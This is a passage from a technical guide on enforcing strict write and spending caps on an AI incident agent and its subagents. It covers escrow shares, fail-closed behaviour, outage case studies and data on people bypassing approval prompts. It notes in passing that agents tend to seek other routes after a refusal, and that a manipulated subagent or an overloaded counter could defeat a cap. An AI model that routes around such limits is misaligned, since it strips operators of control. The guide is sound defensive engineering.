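Suppose the shop gives each worker 10 writes and doesn't allow transfers. The fault turns out to be in A's region. A makes 10 writes and has to stop, although B and C have 20 unused writes between them. The agent stays within its cap but stops after using only a third of it.

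A fixed split can waste even more when the number of workers isn't known in advance because, as Zhu and Wang point out, it has to allow for the largest possible number. If the shop plans for ten workers, each gets three writes. If only two start, 24 writes can't be used.

A share can also be too small to use. Suppose ten subagents split a $5 budget, and each model call costs about 10 cents but must reserve 60 cents. Each subagent has 50 cents, so none can make a call. The same thing happened in Khan's delegation experiment when three subagents split a budget of 60 units.

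More accurate estimates reduce this problem, but they can't help with a cap of two rollbacks shared by three workers, because at least one worker will get none. Very small caps are usually better kept in a central counter or given to one worker.

### Topping up a share

Workers can waste less of the cap if they start with nothing and draw on a central pool as they need it. Suppose a worker requests a batch only when it has a write to make and no allowance left. For three workers and a cap of 30:

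| Batch size | Requests to the pool for 30 writes | Most writes a cut-off worker can make | Most writes left idle when another worker runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The idle figures assume the pool is empty and the other two workers have each used only one write from their latest batch. With a batch size of 1, the pool is a central counter. Larger batches let workers continue longer without the network but can leave more allowance unused.

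Machines using the Bounded Counter can transfer parts of their shares to each other, so they don't need a central pool. When a machine's share falls below a set threshold, it requests half the difference between its share and that of a machine with more. If A has 0 and C has 10, A requests 5. In these background transfers, a machine never gives away more than half of its share. If a machine still runs out, it can request more before it acts or refuse the action.

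Topping up early reduces the risk that a worker has nothing left when a partition begins, but the shop can't rely on this completely. The worker that needs the most writes is also the most likely to have just used up its share.

Transfers need protection against lost and repeated messages. In the Bounded Counter, C records the total it has ever given to A and sends A that total. Receiving the same total twice changes nothing, and a later message makes up for a lost one. When A requests more, it includes the latest total it has received. If C's total is higher, C has already answered the request, so it ignores it.

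Zhu and Wang handle transfers between separate databases by removing the allowance from the sender first, so neither side can spend it while it is in transit. A single permanent record then determines whether the receiver has accepted the transfer or the sender has cancelled it. A timeout doesn't count as a cancellation, just as it doesn't justify refunding a payment.

### When a machine goes silent

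Suppose C has 10 writes, reports using two, and then stops responding. The other workers' copies show eight left, but C may have used those since its last report. If the coordinator gave those eight to A, the agent could make 38 writes in total.

Balegas and colleagues say the remaining sites can recover the share of a data centre that has failed permanently, because the table shows what it owned. For a strict cap, that is safe only if the table includes everything C did before it failed. The coordinator first has to stop C from acting again, using a fencing token that the checkout system checks, and then read C's saved record. It can reclaim only the part of C's share that C never used or reserved.

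If C loses its disk, the safe choice is to treat C's whole share as used, and the agent loses at most eight writes. Smaller shares reduce this loss, which is another reason to top workers up in small batches.

### Giving subagents their own shares

Delegation creates the same problem within a single task. A coordinator may start subagents, which may start subagents of their own, and together they must stay within the coordinator's limit. Giving each subagent a copy of the limit doesn't keep their combined spending within it. AIP, an identity system for agents, puts a dollar ceiling in each permission token, and the ceiling can't rise as agents delegate. But according to Zhu and Wang, AIP relies on the surrounding software to track total spending. Two subagents could therefore each spend the full amount, as in TokenOps before Microsoft fixed it.

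Zhu and Wang instead give every unit of the budget exactly one owner. Suppose the shop's original 20 writes are numbered tickets. The coordinator gives tickets 1–6 to worker A and 7–12 to worker B, and keeps 13–20. The same transaction that creates the workers' shares removes those tickets from the coordinator. A can then give tickets 5 and 6 to its own subagent, which leaves A with four. The total stays at 20 no matter how many levels of delegation there are. Software can store ranges or balances instead of individual tickets, as long as it can prove that they don't overlap.

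A share can cover several resources, such as $40 and six API calls. Zhu and Wang don't let an agent exchange one resource for another without separate authorisation, so it can't turn unused dollars into extra production writes. A subagent also can't have broader permissions than its parent.

The Bounded Counter assumes that every machine follows the rules, which may not be true of a subagent that an attacker has manipulated. *Stingray* (Sridhar, Sonnino and Kokoris-Kogias, 2025) points out that if machines simply split a budget, a single malicious one could approve unlimited spending. Its version requires approval from more than two thirds of the machines, and users can spend only about half of a balance before the machines must synchronise. The shop can avoid both restrictions by keeping each share in an enforcement point that the subagents can't modify.

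If all the subagents can reach the same database, they don't need separate shares to stay within the cap. Shares can still stop one subagent from using up everyone's allowance, but they leave some of it unused.

### Joining branches without counting a share twice

Branches of a task often merge. Suppose A has tickets 1–4 left and B has 7–12, and both pass their results and remaining tickets to a reviewer. The reviewer correctly receives ten tickets.

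Now suppose the coordinator gives tickets 13–20 to A, gets them back unused, and then gives them to B. A still has the old certificate for those eight tickets. If the reviewer adds A's certificate to B's, the total is 16 writes, though only eight exist.

Zhu and Wang therefore allow a join only if every share is current, none of them overlap, and the old shares disappear in the same transaction that creates the new one. They describe three safe ways to bring branches together:

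- Keep the shares separate and choose one for each new action.
- Combine them in a single database, provided that the parts being combined have no actions in progress.
- Transfer what is left of each share to a common database, and combine them there.

Adding up the balances that the branches report isn't safe. A task that depends on two others doesn't automatically own both their budgets.

The evidence for these rules is a proof and a small model with four units of budget. None of the model's 21 reachable states broke the rules. When Zhu and Wang let a join accept old certificates and skip the overlap check, the four units of budget became eight. They removed both checks together, so the result doesn't show what either one does alone. Their tests with real processes and databases didn't include joins, so developers who build joins will need to test them separately.

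### Why both sides can't keep the last write

It would be convenient to leave some of the cap unassigned, so that whichever worker needed it could use it even during a partition. Zhu and Wang prove that this can't work. Suppose one unassigned write remains when a partition separates A from B, and that either worker must be able to use it without contacting the other. Consider three cases:

1. Only A needs to make a write. A must approve it.
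2. Only B needs to make a write. B must approve it.
3. Both need to make a write. To A, this looks exactly like the first case, so A approves. To B, it looks exactly like the second, so B approves too.

The agent has now made two writes with an allowance of one. The proof doesn't depend on crashes or lost data, so more reliable machines wouldn't help. Choosing at random wouldn't help either, because if A and B each independently approved half the time, both would approve a quarter of the time.

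Escrow avoids the contradiction by dropping the requirement that either worker can use the write, so only its owner can. Zhu and Wang also prove that if no transfer crosses the partition, each side can use no more than it owned when the partition began. In the Bounded Counter example, the agent had made 11 writes, and A, B and C had 5, 6 and 8 left. If a partition cuts off C, C can make 8 more writes, while A and B can make 11 between them and still transfer allowance to each other. The total therefore can't exceed 30.

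### Which design to use

The shop should keep its count in one database unless its workers have to continue during a partition. In that case it could, for example, keep 21 of the 30 writes in the central database and give each worker an emergency share of three. The workers would use the central allowance while they could reach it and their own shares when they couldn't. At most six writes would be unused when the third worker ran out.

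For larger systems with many users whose budgets span several servers, *Token Budgets* recommends using a distributed quota service to allocate allowance to the servers, instead of keeping a counter inside each process.

The table compares the basic designs for three workers and a cap of 30, assuming that every write goes through an enforcement point, each write can take effect only once, and no machine loses its records.

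| Design | Worst overshoot | Delay before a write | During a partition | Idle allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | 0 | One round trip to the database | Only workers that can reach the database can act | None |
| Consensus | 0 | A round trip to the leader, plus one between the leader and a majority | Only workers that can reach a leader with a majority can act | None |
| Plain CRDT counter | 60 | Almost none | Every worker can continue, even past the cap | None |
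| Escrow shares | 0 | Almost none, or a round trip when a share runs out | Each worker can continue until its share runs out | Up to 20 with fixed equal shares; less with small top-ups |

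## Decide what happens when the counter cannot be reached

Whichever of these designs the shop chooses, a worker will sometimes request a write and get no response. The operator should decide in advance what happens then, or the outcome will depend on how a programmer happened to handle the error.

### Four choices

The enforcement point can refuse the action (fail closed), allow it (fail open), queue it until the counter returns, or charge it to a small allowance that the worker already holds. The best choice depends on how much harm an extra action could do and whether anyone could repair it, so one agent may need all four:

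| Choice | Suits | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Harm that nobody can undo | Deleting customer data, paying a supplier |
| Allow | Soft limits, where an extra action costs little | Reading logs |
| Queue | Actions that can wait | Sending customers an apology |
| Use a prepaid allowance | Urgent actions that someone could reverse | Adding a server |

Undoing an action doesn't restore the cap, so failing open turns a hard cap into a soft one even for reversible actions.

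A queued action needs a reservation before it leaves the queue. The harness should also check that the shop still wants the action, because a rollback that has waited two hours could undo an engineer's fix. While the action is queued, the harness should tell the model that it is pending.

Refusing writes can also do harm if it stops the agent halfway through a change. Reserving two writes for finishing or undoing a change doesn't help if the reserve is recorded only in the counter that the worker can't reach.

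### How often a check will fail

Suppose the counter fails to answer one check in a thousand, and each check fails independently. If p is the probability that a check fails and n is the number of checks in a session, then:

P(at least one failed check) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Checks per session | Sessions with a failed check | If the harness retries each failed check once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.002% |
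| 200 | 18.1% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 0.05% |

If the limit fails closed and the harness doesn't retry, a counter that answers 99.9% of checks would cause at least one refusal in about 18% of sessions with 200 checks. If each action needs an answer from three separate counters, 200 actions require 600 checks, and 45% of sessions have at least one refusal. This is another reason to keep related counts in one row.

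One retry nearly solves the problem, because both attempts have to fail. It's safe as long as the retry carries the same action key.

However, real failures tend to cluster. Suppose the counter still fails 0.1% of the time, but in one outage of nearly nine hours a year. If sessions last an hour and start at random times, only about 0.11% of them overlap with the outage. Those sessions lose about 180 of their 200 checks on average, and an immediate retry doesn't help. Agents would work normally for months, then all stop at once if they fail closed, or all lose their limits if they fail open.

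An incident agent also starts when something has already failed, and the same fault may have taken down the counter. Suppose the shop has 50 incidents a year, and in five of them one fault takes down both the checkout and the counter. The agent would then have no counter in 10% of its sessions, even though the counter works 99.9% of the year.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, a faulty quota check disrupted Google Cloud around the world. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, blames a component called Service Control. It checks each request to Google's services for authorisation, policy and quota. The failure developed as follows:

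1. On 29 May, Google added code to Service Control for extra quota checks. It released the code region by region, but no policy used it yet, so the gradual release didn't reveal the bug.
2. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Replication copied it worldwide within seconds.
3. The new code couldn't handle the blank fields and crashed. Service Control restarted, read the same policy and crashed again, in every region.
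4. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. Google had built a "red button" for turning off this particular check, and finished applying it within 40 minutes of the start.
5. In some larger regions, so many Service Control tasks restarted at once that they overloaded the policy database. The region us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Google recovered by bypassing the faulty quota check, according to its first account, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. Until then, requests failed regardless of how close the customer was to a quota. Ventrata had problems with its web checkout and payments. According to GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025), the outage affected all users of several services, including the runners that test and deploy code, for 2 hours and 56 minutes.

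ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Google, found that Spotify kept getting authorisation errors, while Fitbit got a mix of timeouts and server errors. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as a denial. Google's report mentions only crashes. In either case, the system failed closed without anyone having chosen that behaviour.

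Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails. This is sensible for quotas, because letting some customers exceed a quota for an hour may add load, but blocking every customer is much worse.

The outage is weaker evidence about limits meant for safety. Google's report describes the disruption caused by refusing legitimate requests, but a safety limit also has to prevent harmful ones, and the report doesn't discuss the harm those would do if accepted. Service Control also checks whether requests are authorised. Google doesn't say how its promise applies to that check, but it presumably doesn't intend to accept requests from people without permission.

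Several of the lessons do apply to the shop:

- **Keep checks separate.** The agent should still be able to read logs when the write counter is down.
- **Make overrides narrow.** Google's red button turned off one faulty check. A similar override at the shop should also expire, since people may otherwise leave the limit off for good.
- **Spread out reconnections.** Google plans to use randomised waits that get longer after each failure. This matters little for three workers, but a company with thousands of agents could overload its counter just as it recovers.
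- **Avoid shared dependencies.** Google's status page was down too, which delayed its first public report by about an hour. Some customers also lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

### What existing limiters do

By default, most of the limiters compared here keep accepting requests when they can't reach their counter. For Stripe's rate limiters, ptarjan recommends catching every error so that a bug or a Redis failure doesn't affect customers. The other entries come from *Rate limit (proto)* for Envoy, a network proxy; *config_settings* for LiteLLM; *Budgets and Costs* for Zuplo, which sells an AI gateway; and the documentation for shekel, a budget library for model calls.

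| Limiter | Default when it can't reach the counter | How to make it refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe's advice | Allow | None suggested |
| Envoy | Allow | `failure_mode_deny: true` |
| LiteLLM, rate limits | Each instance counts separately in memory | `fail_closed_rate_limit_enforcement: true` |
| LiteLLM, budgets | Doesn't refuse just because it can't verify spending | `fail_closed_budget_enforcement: true` |
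| Zuplo, budgets | Allow, even if the app is already over budget | `throwOnFailure: true` |
| shekel | Refuse | Already the default |

Zuplo and shekel both limit spending on AI but have opposite defaults, so an operator can't infer the behaviour from a name like "budget" and has to look up the setting.

A slow counter can cause more trouble than one that is down. *Making the AI Gateway Resilient to Redis Failures* (Jaffer, 2026) describes LiteLLM's experience with a Redis server that still accepts connections but takes 20 to 30 seconds to time out. With 100 copies of the gateway, requests pile up and then all fall back to the Postgres database at once, which gets 100 times its normal load and fails too.

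LiteLLM now has a circuit breaker, which temporarily stops calls to a failing service. After five failures in a row, the gateway skips Redis and continues immediately. After 60 seconds, it sends Redis one test request and returns to normal if that succeeds. The shop could use the same method to notice quickly that its counter is down, but it would still have to decide what its workers do next.

Jaffer says that Postgres keeps enforcing rate limits while Redis is down. The current LiteLLM settings describe a weaker fallback, in which each instance enforces the limit using a count in its own memory. LiteLLM's *What Needs Redis* explains that, with separate counts, four workers under a limit of 100 requests a minute can allow 400.

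The strict budget setting makes LiteLLM check spending against the database for every request that has a budget. LiteLLM refuses the request if neither Redis nor the database can verify the amount. According to LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1*, the setting now also makes it refuse a request whose worst-case cost exceeds the remaining budget. For a request with no output limit, the worst case assumes about 16,000 output tokens. At $50 per million output tokens, the price listed there for GPT-6 Astra, those tokens cost about 80 cents, so LiteLLM would refuse a request from a user with 75 cents left even if the answer would be short.

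Some failures are easy to miss because requests keep working. If an operator sets a global budget but runs LiteLLM without a database, LiteLLM logs one warning at startup and never enforces the budget, according to its *Budgets, Rate Limits*.

LiteLLM's *Production Best Practices* describes an optional setting that lets requests through when the gateway can't reach the database to verify a user's key. If the database returns a query error, the gateway still refuses the request. LiteLLM recommends this setting only on private networks. A cap should treat an unreachable database and a query error the same way, because the worker has no confirmed reservation in either case.

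Envoy's default timeout can cause similar trouble, because Envoy waits only 20 milliseconds for the service that keeps the count. In the Bounded Counter experiments, a round trip between data centres took at least about 80 milliseconds. At that distance every check would time out, and because Envoy by default lets requests through when a check fails, the limit would never apply. Operators can detect this with `failure_mode_allowed`, a statistic that counts requests let through despite an error and is described in Envoy's *Rate limit*.

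Envoy can also refuse only some requests during an outage, such as half. This may protect a server from overload by roughly halving its load. It does little to enforce a cap on an agent that retries, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of getting a write through within five attempts.

### Why a cap on payments is different

Failing open makes sense for most traffic limits. ptarjan recommends rate limiters only where users can slow down without affecting the outcome of their requests. Such a limiter controls when requests happen, so if it stops working for an hour, the server has a busy hour. But if a cap on payments fails, the extra money sent is still gone after the counter recovers.

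Refusing everything would also do less harm at the shop than at Stripe. If Stripe's rate limiter did this whenever Redis failed, every customer's business would stop. The shop's cap would stop only one agent, and an engineer could still make urgent changes by hand.

A cap also matters most when an agent is misbehaving, which may be when its counter is most likely to fail. A runaway agent could overload the counter with requests. If the cap fails open, the overload would remove the limit that should have stopped the agent. An attacker could cause the same overload on purpose.

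The possible loss from failing open grows with the length of the outage. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report spent about $50,000 in under an hour. At that pace, an agent whose spending cap failed open for 2 hours and 40 minutes, the time Google's slowest region took to recover, could spend more than $130,000.

The cap should therefore fail closed for payments, deletions and other actions that nobody can reliably undo. Adding a server is a harder case, because the shop may lose sales every minute it waits.

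### Two prepaid writes for each worker

The shop can keep working through a short outage, without exceeding its cap, by giving each worker two writes in advance. This is a small escrow share, kept for emergencies. The central counter starts with 14 of the 20 writes, and workers A, B and C hold the other six. Suppose the counter goes down after nine writes:

| Moment | Left in the counter | A holds | B holds | C holds | Writes made |
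|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session starts | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The counter goes down | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| A makes two writes and B makes one | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| A asks for another write | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 (A has to wait) |
| The counter returns and tops up A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The writes made and the writes still available always add up to 20. Even if the workers use all 14 central writes and then lose contact with the counter, they can make only six more, which they already hold.

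Each worker needs its own enforcement point, which the agent can't modify and which can reach the checkout system without the central counter. Preallocated writes follow the same rules as central ones. The enforcement point saves each reservation to disk before sending anything, and it keeps counting writes with uncertain outcomes against the limit.

A worker may also lose contact while requesting a reservation from the central counter, so the counter may have reserved a write even though the worker never receives the reply. If a quick retry fails, the worker can use a write reserved in advance, with the same action key. If the action has two reservations when the counter returns, the enforcement point can cancel the central one because the advance reservation covers the action. Until then, the agent has one write fewer than it should, which is safe.

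This also means workers don't have to confirm that the counter is down. If a worker wrongly treats it as down, it uses a reserved write earlier than necessary, but the total still can't exceed 20.

Two writes per worker won't cover a long outage. If a worker usually makes one write every 20 minutes, two writes last about 40 minutes, which is how long Google took to turn off its faulty check. An outage of 2 hours and 40 minutes would take eight writes per worker, or 24 for all three, which is more than the whole cap. Once a worker runs out, it should refuse or queue further writes and alert the on-call engineer.

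The shop should also restrict how workers use the writes allotted to them in advance. Adding a server is a suitable use, but deletions should always wait for the counter. Rollbacks should too, because their limit of two is too small to split between three workers.

As with any escrow share, some of the allowance may go unused, since one worker can run out while the other two still hold four writes.

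### How cash machines handle the same problem

Banks face a similar choice when a cash machine can't check a customer's balance. On 1 March 2011, database problems at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia affected more than 40 machines in New South Wales. The bank said the machines were in standby mode and couldn't identify balances, according to East & Partners' *Commbank glitch creates cash giveaway* (2011). Banking Day's *Guilty plea follows ATM frenzy* describes standby mode as a standard response that lets customers withdraw cash within limits, whether or not they have the money.

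The limits kept the losses small, but people could still take advantage. One man reportedly withdrew A$1,500 by using three machines ten times. Users reported large crowds at machines in central Sydney, according to iTnews' *System error hits CommBank ATMs*. A bank employee said the bank had records of all the withdrawals and would charge them to customers' accounts later.

Something similar happened at the Bank of Ireland in August 2023, though the cause may have been different. DW's *Bank of Ireland fixes 'free money' glitch after ATM rush* (2023) reports that customers could withdraw up to €1,000 more than they had, and that police went to the machines after the news spread on social media. Losses during an outage can therefore be much larger than normal behaviour would suggest. An attacker who controls an agent could also exploit a limit known to fail open.

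The bank accepts a limited loss by allowing cash machine withdrawals that may exceed the customer's balance. The shop's prepaid writes can't take the agent over its cap, because the shop subtracts them from the cap beforehand. If the shop copied the bank and gave each worker two extra writes during an outage, the agent could make 26 writes. If it gave them out again in a second outage, the total could reach 32.

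A bank can often accept this risk because it knows who took the money and can ask for it back. That works for some of an agent's spending, but not for deleted customer data.

Sweden expanded a similar arrangement for shops on 1 July 2026, giving customers more options to buy essential goods with a physical card and PIN when data connections fail. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* says the agreement covers disruptions of up to seven days and also covers an offline limit on the card itself. The central bank also wants card networks to let shops accept offline payments of at least 2,000 kronor at the card issuer's risk.

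A limit on each card payment doesn't cap a customer's total spending, because the customer can pay several times. To cap the total, the limit can be stored on the card so that it applies across every shop. Similarly, the limit on writes allotted to each worker in advance should cover the whole outage, and any top-up should come only from what remains of the cap.

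## Keep operators from switching the limit off

Operators may switch off a cap that often refuses legitimate work. If the cap stops the shop's agent halfway through fixing the checkout, the engineer on call can switch it off, and the cap then protects nothing until someone switches it back on. A strict limit could therefore be less safe in practice than a slightly looser one. The strength of this argument depends on how often people switch safeguards off, and why. Most of the evidence on this comes from safeguards other than action caps.

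### Guards on factory machines

Many factory machines have guards, such as a door that stops the machine when someone opens it, and workers sometimes defeat them. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, surveyed 839 people about this between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. Their average estimate, published in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, is that 27.2% of machines have a defeated safeguard, 17.2% temporarily, for a particular task, and 10% permanently.

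When DGUV asked which tasks most often lead people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, where a worker may need to watch the machine move. People also seem to defeat the most obstructive guards most often. In the survey, 45.4% of respondents reported that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, compared with 14.9% for less obstructive devices such as light barriers.

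About half of the respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of the defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. This doesn't prove that tolerance causes accidents, because managers at companies with more defeated safeguards also have more chances to find out about one.

The figures are estimates from people who chose to answer, many of whom DGUV found through trade fairs and social media. According to DGUV, a study published in 2006 estimated that at least 37% of machines were affected, but the two samples differ too much to show how far the problem has shrunk. A guard also gets in the way during every repair, whereas a cap has no effect until it is reached. The troubleshooting finding probably carries over best, because the shop's agent works only when something has already gone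 wrong.

### Approval prompts and the modes that skip them

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before running a command, and most also have a mode that skips the question. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses them. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

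Most prompts are for safe commands, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself. To find out whether people still read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, in which a classifier judges each action instead. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, so they don't approve everything automatically.

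OpenAI found similar behaviour with Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that users frustrated by restrictions switched to a mode with no enforced rules or wrote exceptions that were far too broad. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost anything.

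Smaller studies suggest why people do this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. Because the sample includes only cases of damage, it can't show how risky automatic approval is overall.

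New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some of that increase probably reflects growing trust rather than frustration.

These figures don't predict how often operators would switch off a cap. An approval prompt can interrupt someone hundreds of times a day, while a cap of 20 writes should rarely interrupt anyone. A badly built cap that refuses work every day would be more comparable to an approval prompt.

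### Limits that resemble a cap

Loop detectors are a closer match, because they stop an agent that keeps repeating itself. In June 2026, the coding agent Qwen Code had a check that halted a run after five identical tool calls, even for users who had loop detection turned off. Detection was off by default "to avoid false-positive interruptions", according to the setting's description, and users running the agent unattended had lost the only documented way to disable the check. *fix(core): honor skipLoopDetection for the deterministic tool-call loop* (wenshao, 2026) made the check optional again. One reviewer approved the fix but pointed out that it reversed a deliberate decision to catch obvious loops by default.

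Qwen Code's documentation lists loop detection as on by default, so operators who rely on it should test it. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a switch for disabling loop detection, added because of false positives, but detection is on by default. OpenClaw's *loop detection* lists the feature as off by default. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue of overruns, so leaving detection off has a real downside. These examples show that developers weaken a guard when it interrupts good work, but not how many users turn one off or what happens when they do.

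Companies sometimes respond by adjusting the limit instead of removing it. In March 2026, GitHub discovered that it had been undercounting the tokens used by Copilot, its coding assistant. Many users then ran into the rate limits, and GitHub raised them over two days until refusals returned to their previous level, according to its *Copilot update*. The same month, GitHub accidentally applied a configuration meant for staff testing. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) reports that 66% of active Pro+ users got unexpected errors during the incident, which lasted nearly two and a half hours. GitHub reverted the configuration and kept the limiter. But these limits protect GitHub's own capacity, and its customers couldn't switch them off.

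Google bypassed a faulty quota check to end its 2025 outage, but that was an emergency repair. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often operators remove a cap on agent actions because it refused legitimate work, or on what their agents did afterwards. The argument is a good reason to avoid needless refusals, but the shop can't use it to work out how many refusals are too many.

### Find out why the cap refused

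An operator who sees only "limit reached" may raise the cap or turn it off, when the real problem is a bug in the counting. The enforcement point should therefore log more with each refusal: the cap, the settled use S, the reservations R, the worker's share, the action key and any error. Each row in the table of actions also needs a timestamp. The main causes then look different:

| Cause | What the logs show | What to fix |
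|---|---|---|
| The cap is too low | S is close to the cap, R is close to zero, and every counted write matches a useful change | Raise the cap |
| Retries count twice | Rows with the same fingerprint but different keys appear soon after a timeout, and S + R exceeds the number of real changes | Reuse the saved key |
| Reservations are never released | R stays high, and old rows remain `reserved` or `sent` after their workers have stopped | Run recovery on those rows |
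| Shares sit idle | One worker has nothing left while others still have writes | Use smaller shares or transfers |
| The counter can't be reached | The refusal has no values for S and R, and several workers log timeouts at the same time | Repair the connection, and use prepaid writes meanwhile |

Counting a retry twice is correct if the checkout system ignores idempotency keys. Recovery can't release a `sent` row just because it is old. With a spending cap, large refunds at settlement suggest that the estimates reserve too much.

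Suppose the enforcement point refuses a write because S is 11 and R is 9, which together reach the cap of 20. If six of the nine reservations are `reserved` rows left by a crashed worker, recovery can cancel them and free six writes under the existing cap. Raising the cap to 30 would also get the agent working again, but if recovery later cancelled those rows, the agent could make 30 writes even though the operator never decided that 30 was safe.

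A high number of refusals doesn't prove a limit is wrong. Stripe's main rate limiter had rejected millions of requests in the month ptarjan described it, especially from test scripts that had got out of hand. Somebody has to look at a sample of refusals and judge which ones blocked useful work.

### A strict limit with gaps

The risk of switching a limit off is easier to see with numbers. Suppose sessions last an hour and a malfunctioning agent makes a write every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. The shop is choosing between two limits. The first is a strict cap of 20 writes per session. It refuses every write when the counter is down, so operators switch it off for 5% of operating hours. The second allows 20 writes per session plus a fixed allowance of six for outages, and operators leave it on.

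| | Strict cap, off for 5% of hours | Cap with a fixed outage allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Most writes in a session with the limit on | 20 | 26 |
| Most writes in a session with the limit off | No bound; 360 at this pace | The limit stays on |
| Average writes per malfunctioning session | 37 | At most 26 |

If malfunctions are equally likely at any hour, the average for the strict cap is:

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 360 = 37

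The strict cap has the lower average only if operators switch it off in fewer than about 1.8% of hours. Even then, it has no known worst case, because a faster agent or a longer session could make far more than 360 writes.

Malfunctions are unlikely to be spread evenly, because operators would switch the cap off during incidents, when the agent is busiest and its information is least reliable. If half of all malfunctions happened while the cap was off, the average would be 190 writes.

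The shop can improve on both options by taking the six writes out of the original 20, as with the prepaid writes described earlier, so the worst case stays at 20. An outage allowance removes only one cause of refusal, though, and operators may still switch the cap off if 20 writes are too few for ordinary incidents.

### Make a refusal something the agent can work with

A refusal causes less frustration if the agent can carry on safely after it. Xu and colleagues tested this with CapLease, their system for limiting how often an agent can use an approval, on 100 tasks that included an attack. Agents safely completed 9 tasks with an ordinary refusal, 37 when the refusal included a structured reason, and 55 when they also replanned using that reason. In an earlier set of 35 tasks, no unsafe action got through with any version of the refusal message, so better messages didn't weaken enforcement.

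This test covers actions that CapLease was right to refuse, and 45 tasks still failed. It can't show how an agent would cope after reaching a cap. Replanning helps when there is a safer way to do the task, but it can't help an agent add a server when it has no writes left.

Coding agents benefit similarly. In Trębacz and colleagues' internal deployment, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by staff. Claude Code returns each refusal to the model with a reason, so a wrongful block usually leads to only one retry. It stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If every wrongful block ended the session instead, and errors were independent, about 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions would end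 early.

The shop's messages should distinguish between the causes of a refusal, because each calls for a different response. If the cap is full, the agent should stop writing, report what it has done and ask for more. If the counter isn't responding, the agent can try again in a minute. If the outcome of an earlier request is still uncertain, a new request could duplicate it. The message should also tell the agent not to look for another route to production, because *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to seek alternatives after a refusal.

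### Temporary overrides and higher caps

Sometimes the operator does need to give the agent more room. An override should add a stated number of writes, apply to one session and expire by itself. It should also record who approved it and why. The reservation query can enforce the expiry, so nobody has to remember to switch the limit back on:

```sql
UPDATE session_caps
SET reserved = reserved + 1
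WHERE session_id = 'checkout-fix'
  AND settled + reserved + 1 <= cap
    + CASE WHEN override_expires > now()
           THEN override_writes ELSE 0 END;
```

An override of five extra writes raises the limit from 20 to 25 until it expires. If the agent has already made 23 writes by then, the query rejects any more.

People may renew overrides as automatically as they approve prompts, so a second override in the same session should trigger a review of why the first wasn't enough. Overrides can also be too broad. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had rules allowing an interpreter such as Python to run, which in practice allows nearly any command. An override for adding servers shouldn't also cover deletions. There seems to be little published evidence on whether named owners or expiry dates prevent misuse, but an override limited to five writes at least has a known worst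 case.

If ordinary incidents regularly need more than 20 writes, the operator should raise the cap instead of approving an override each time. Cursor, another coding agent, did something similar when it changed its pricing. In *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*, a thread on its user forum, customers complain about having to confirm after every 25 tool calls, and someone replies that the new Pro plan allows 200. On older plans, the limit worked more like a prompt than a cap, because users could keep confirming for another 25 calls as long as they had requests left.

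Raising a cap is safer than removing it, but increases tend to be permanent because nobody has much reason to lower the cap again after a month without trouble. The operator should base the new cap on what successful sessions used, and exclude sessions where a counting bug caused the refusal.

### Trial runs that only log

The shop can avoid many wrongful refusals by running the cap in log-only mode first. The enforcement point still makes every reservation and records which writes it would have refused, but lets them go ahead. ptarjan recommends this kind of "dark launch" for rate limiters, to check whether each block would have been correct and adjust the threshold before enforcing it. He also recommends alerts on how often limits trigger, and the shop should keep these on after the trial.

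A log-only cap doesn't stop any writes, so the shop should also enforce a higher cap. For example, it could log at 20 writes and refuse at 40. The trial also needs an end date, or log-only mode may become permanent.

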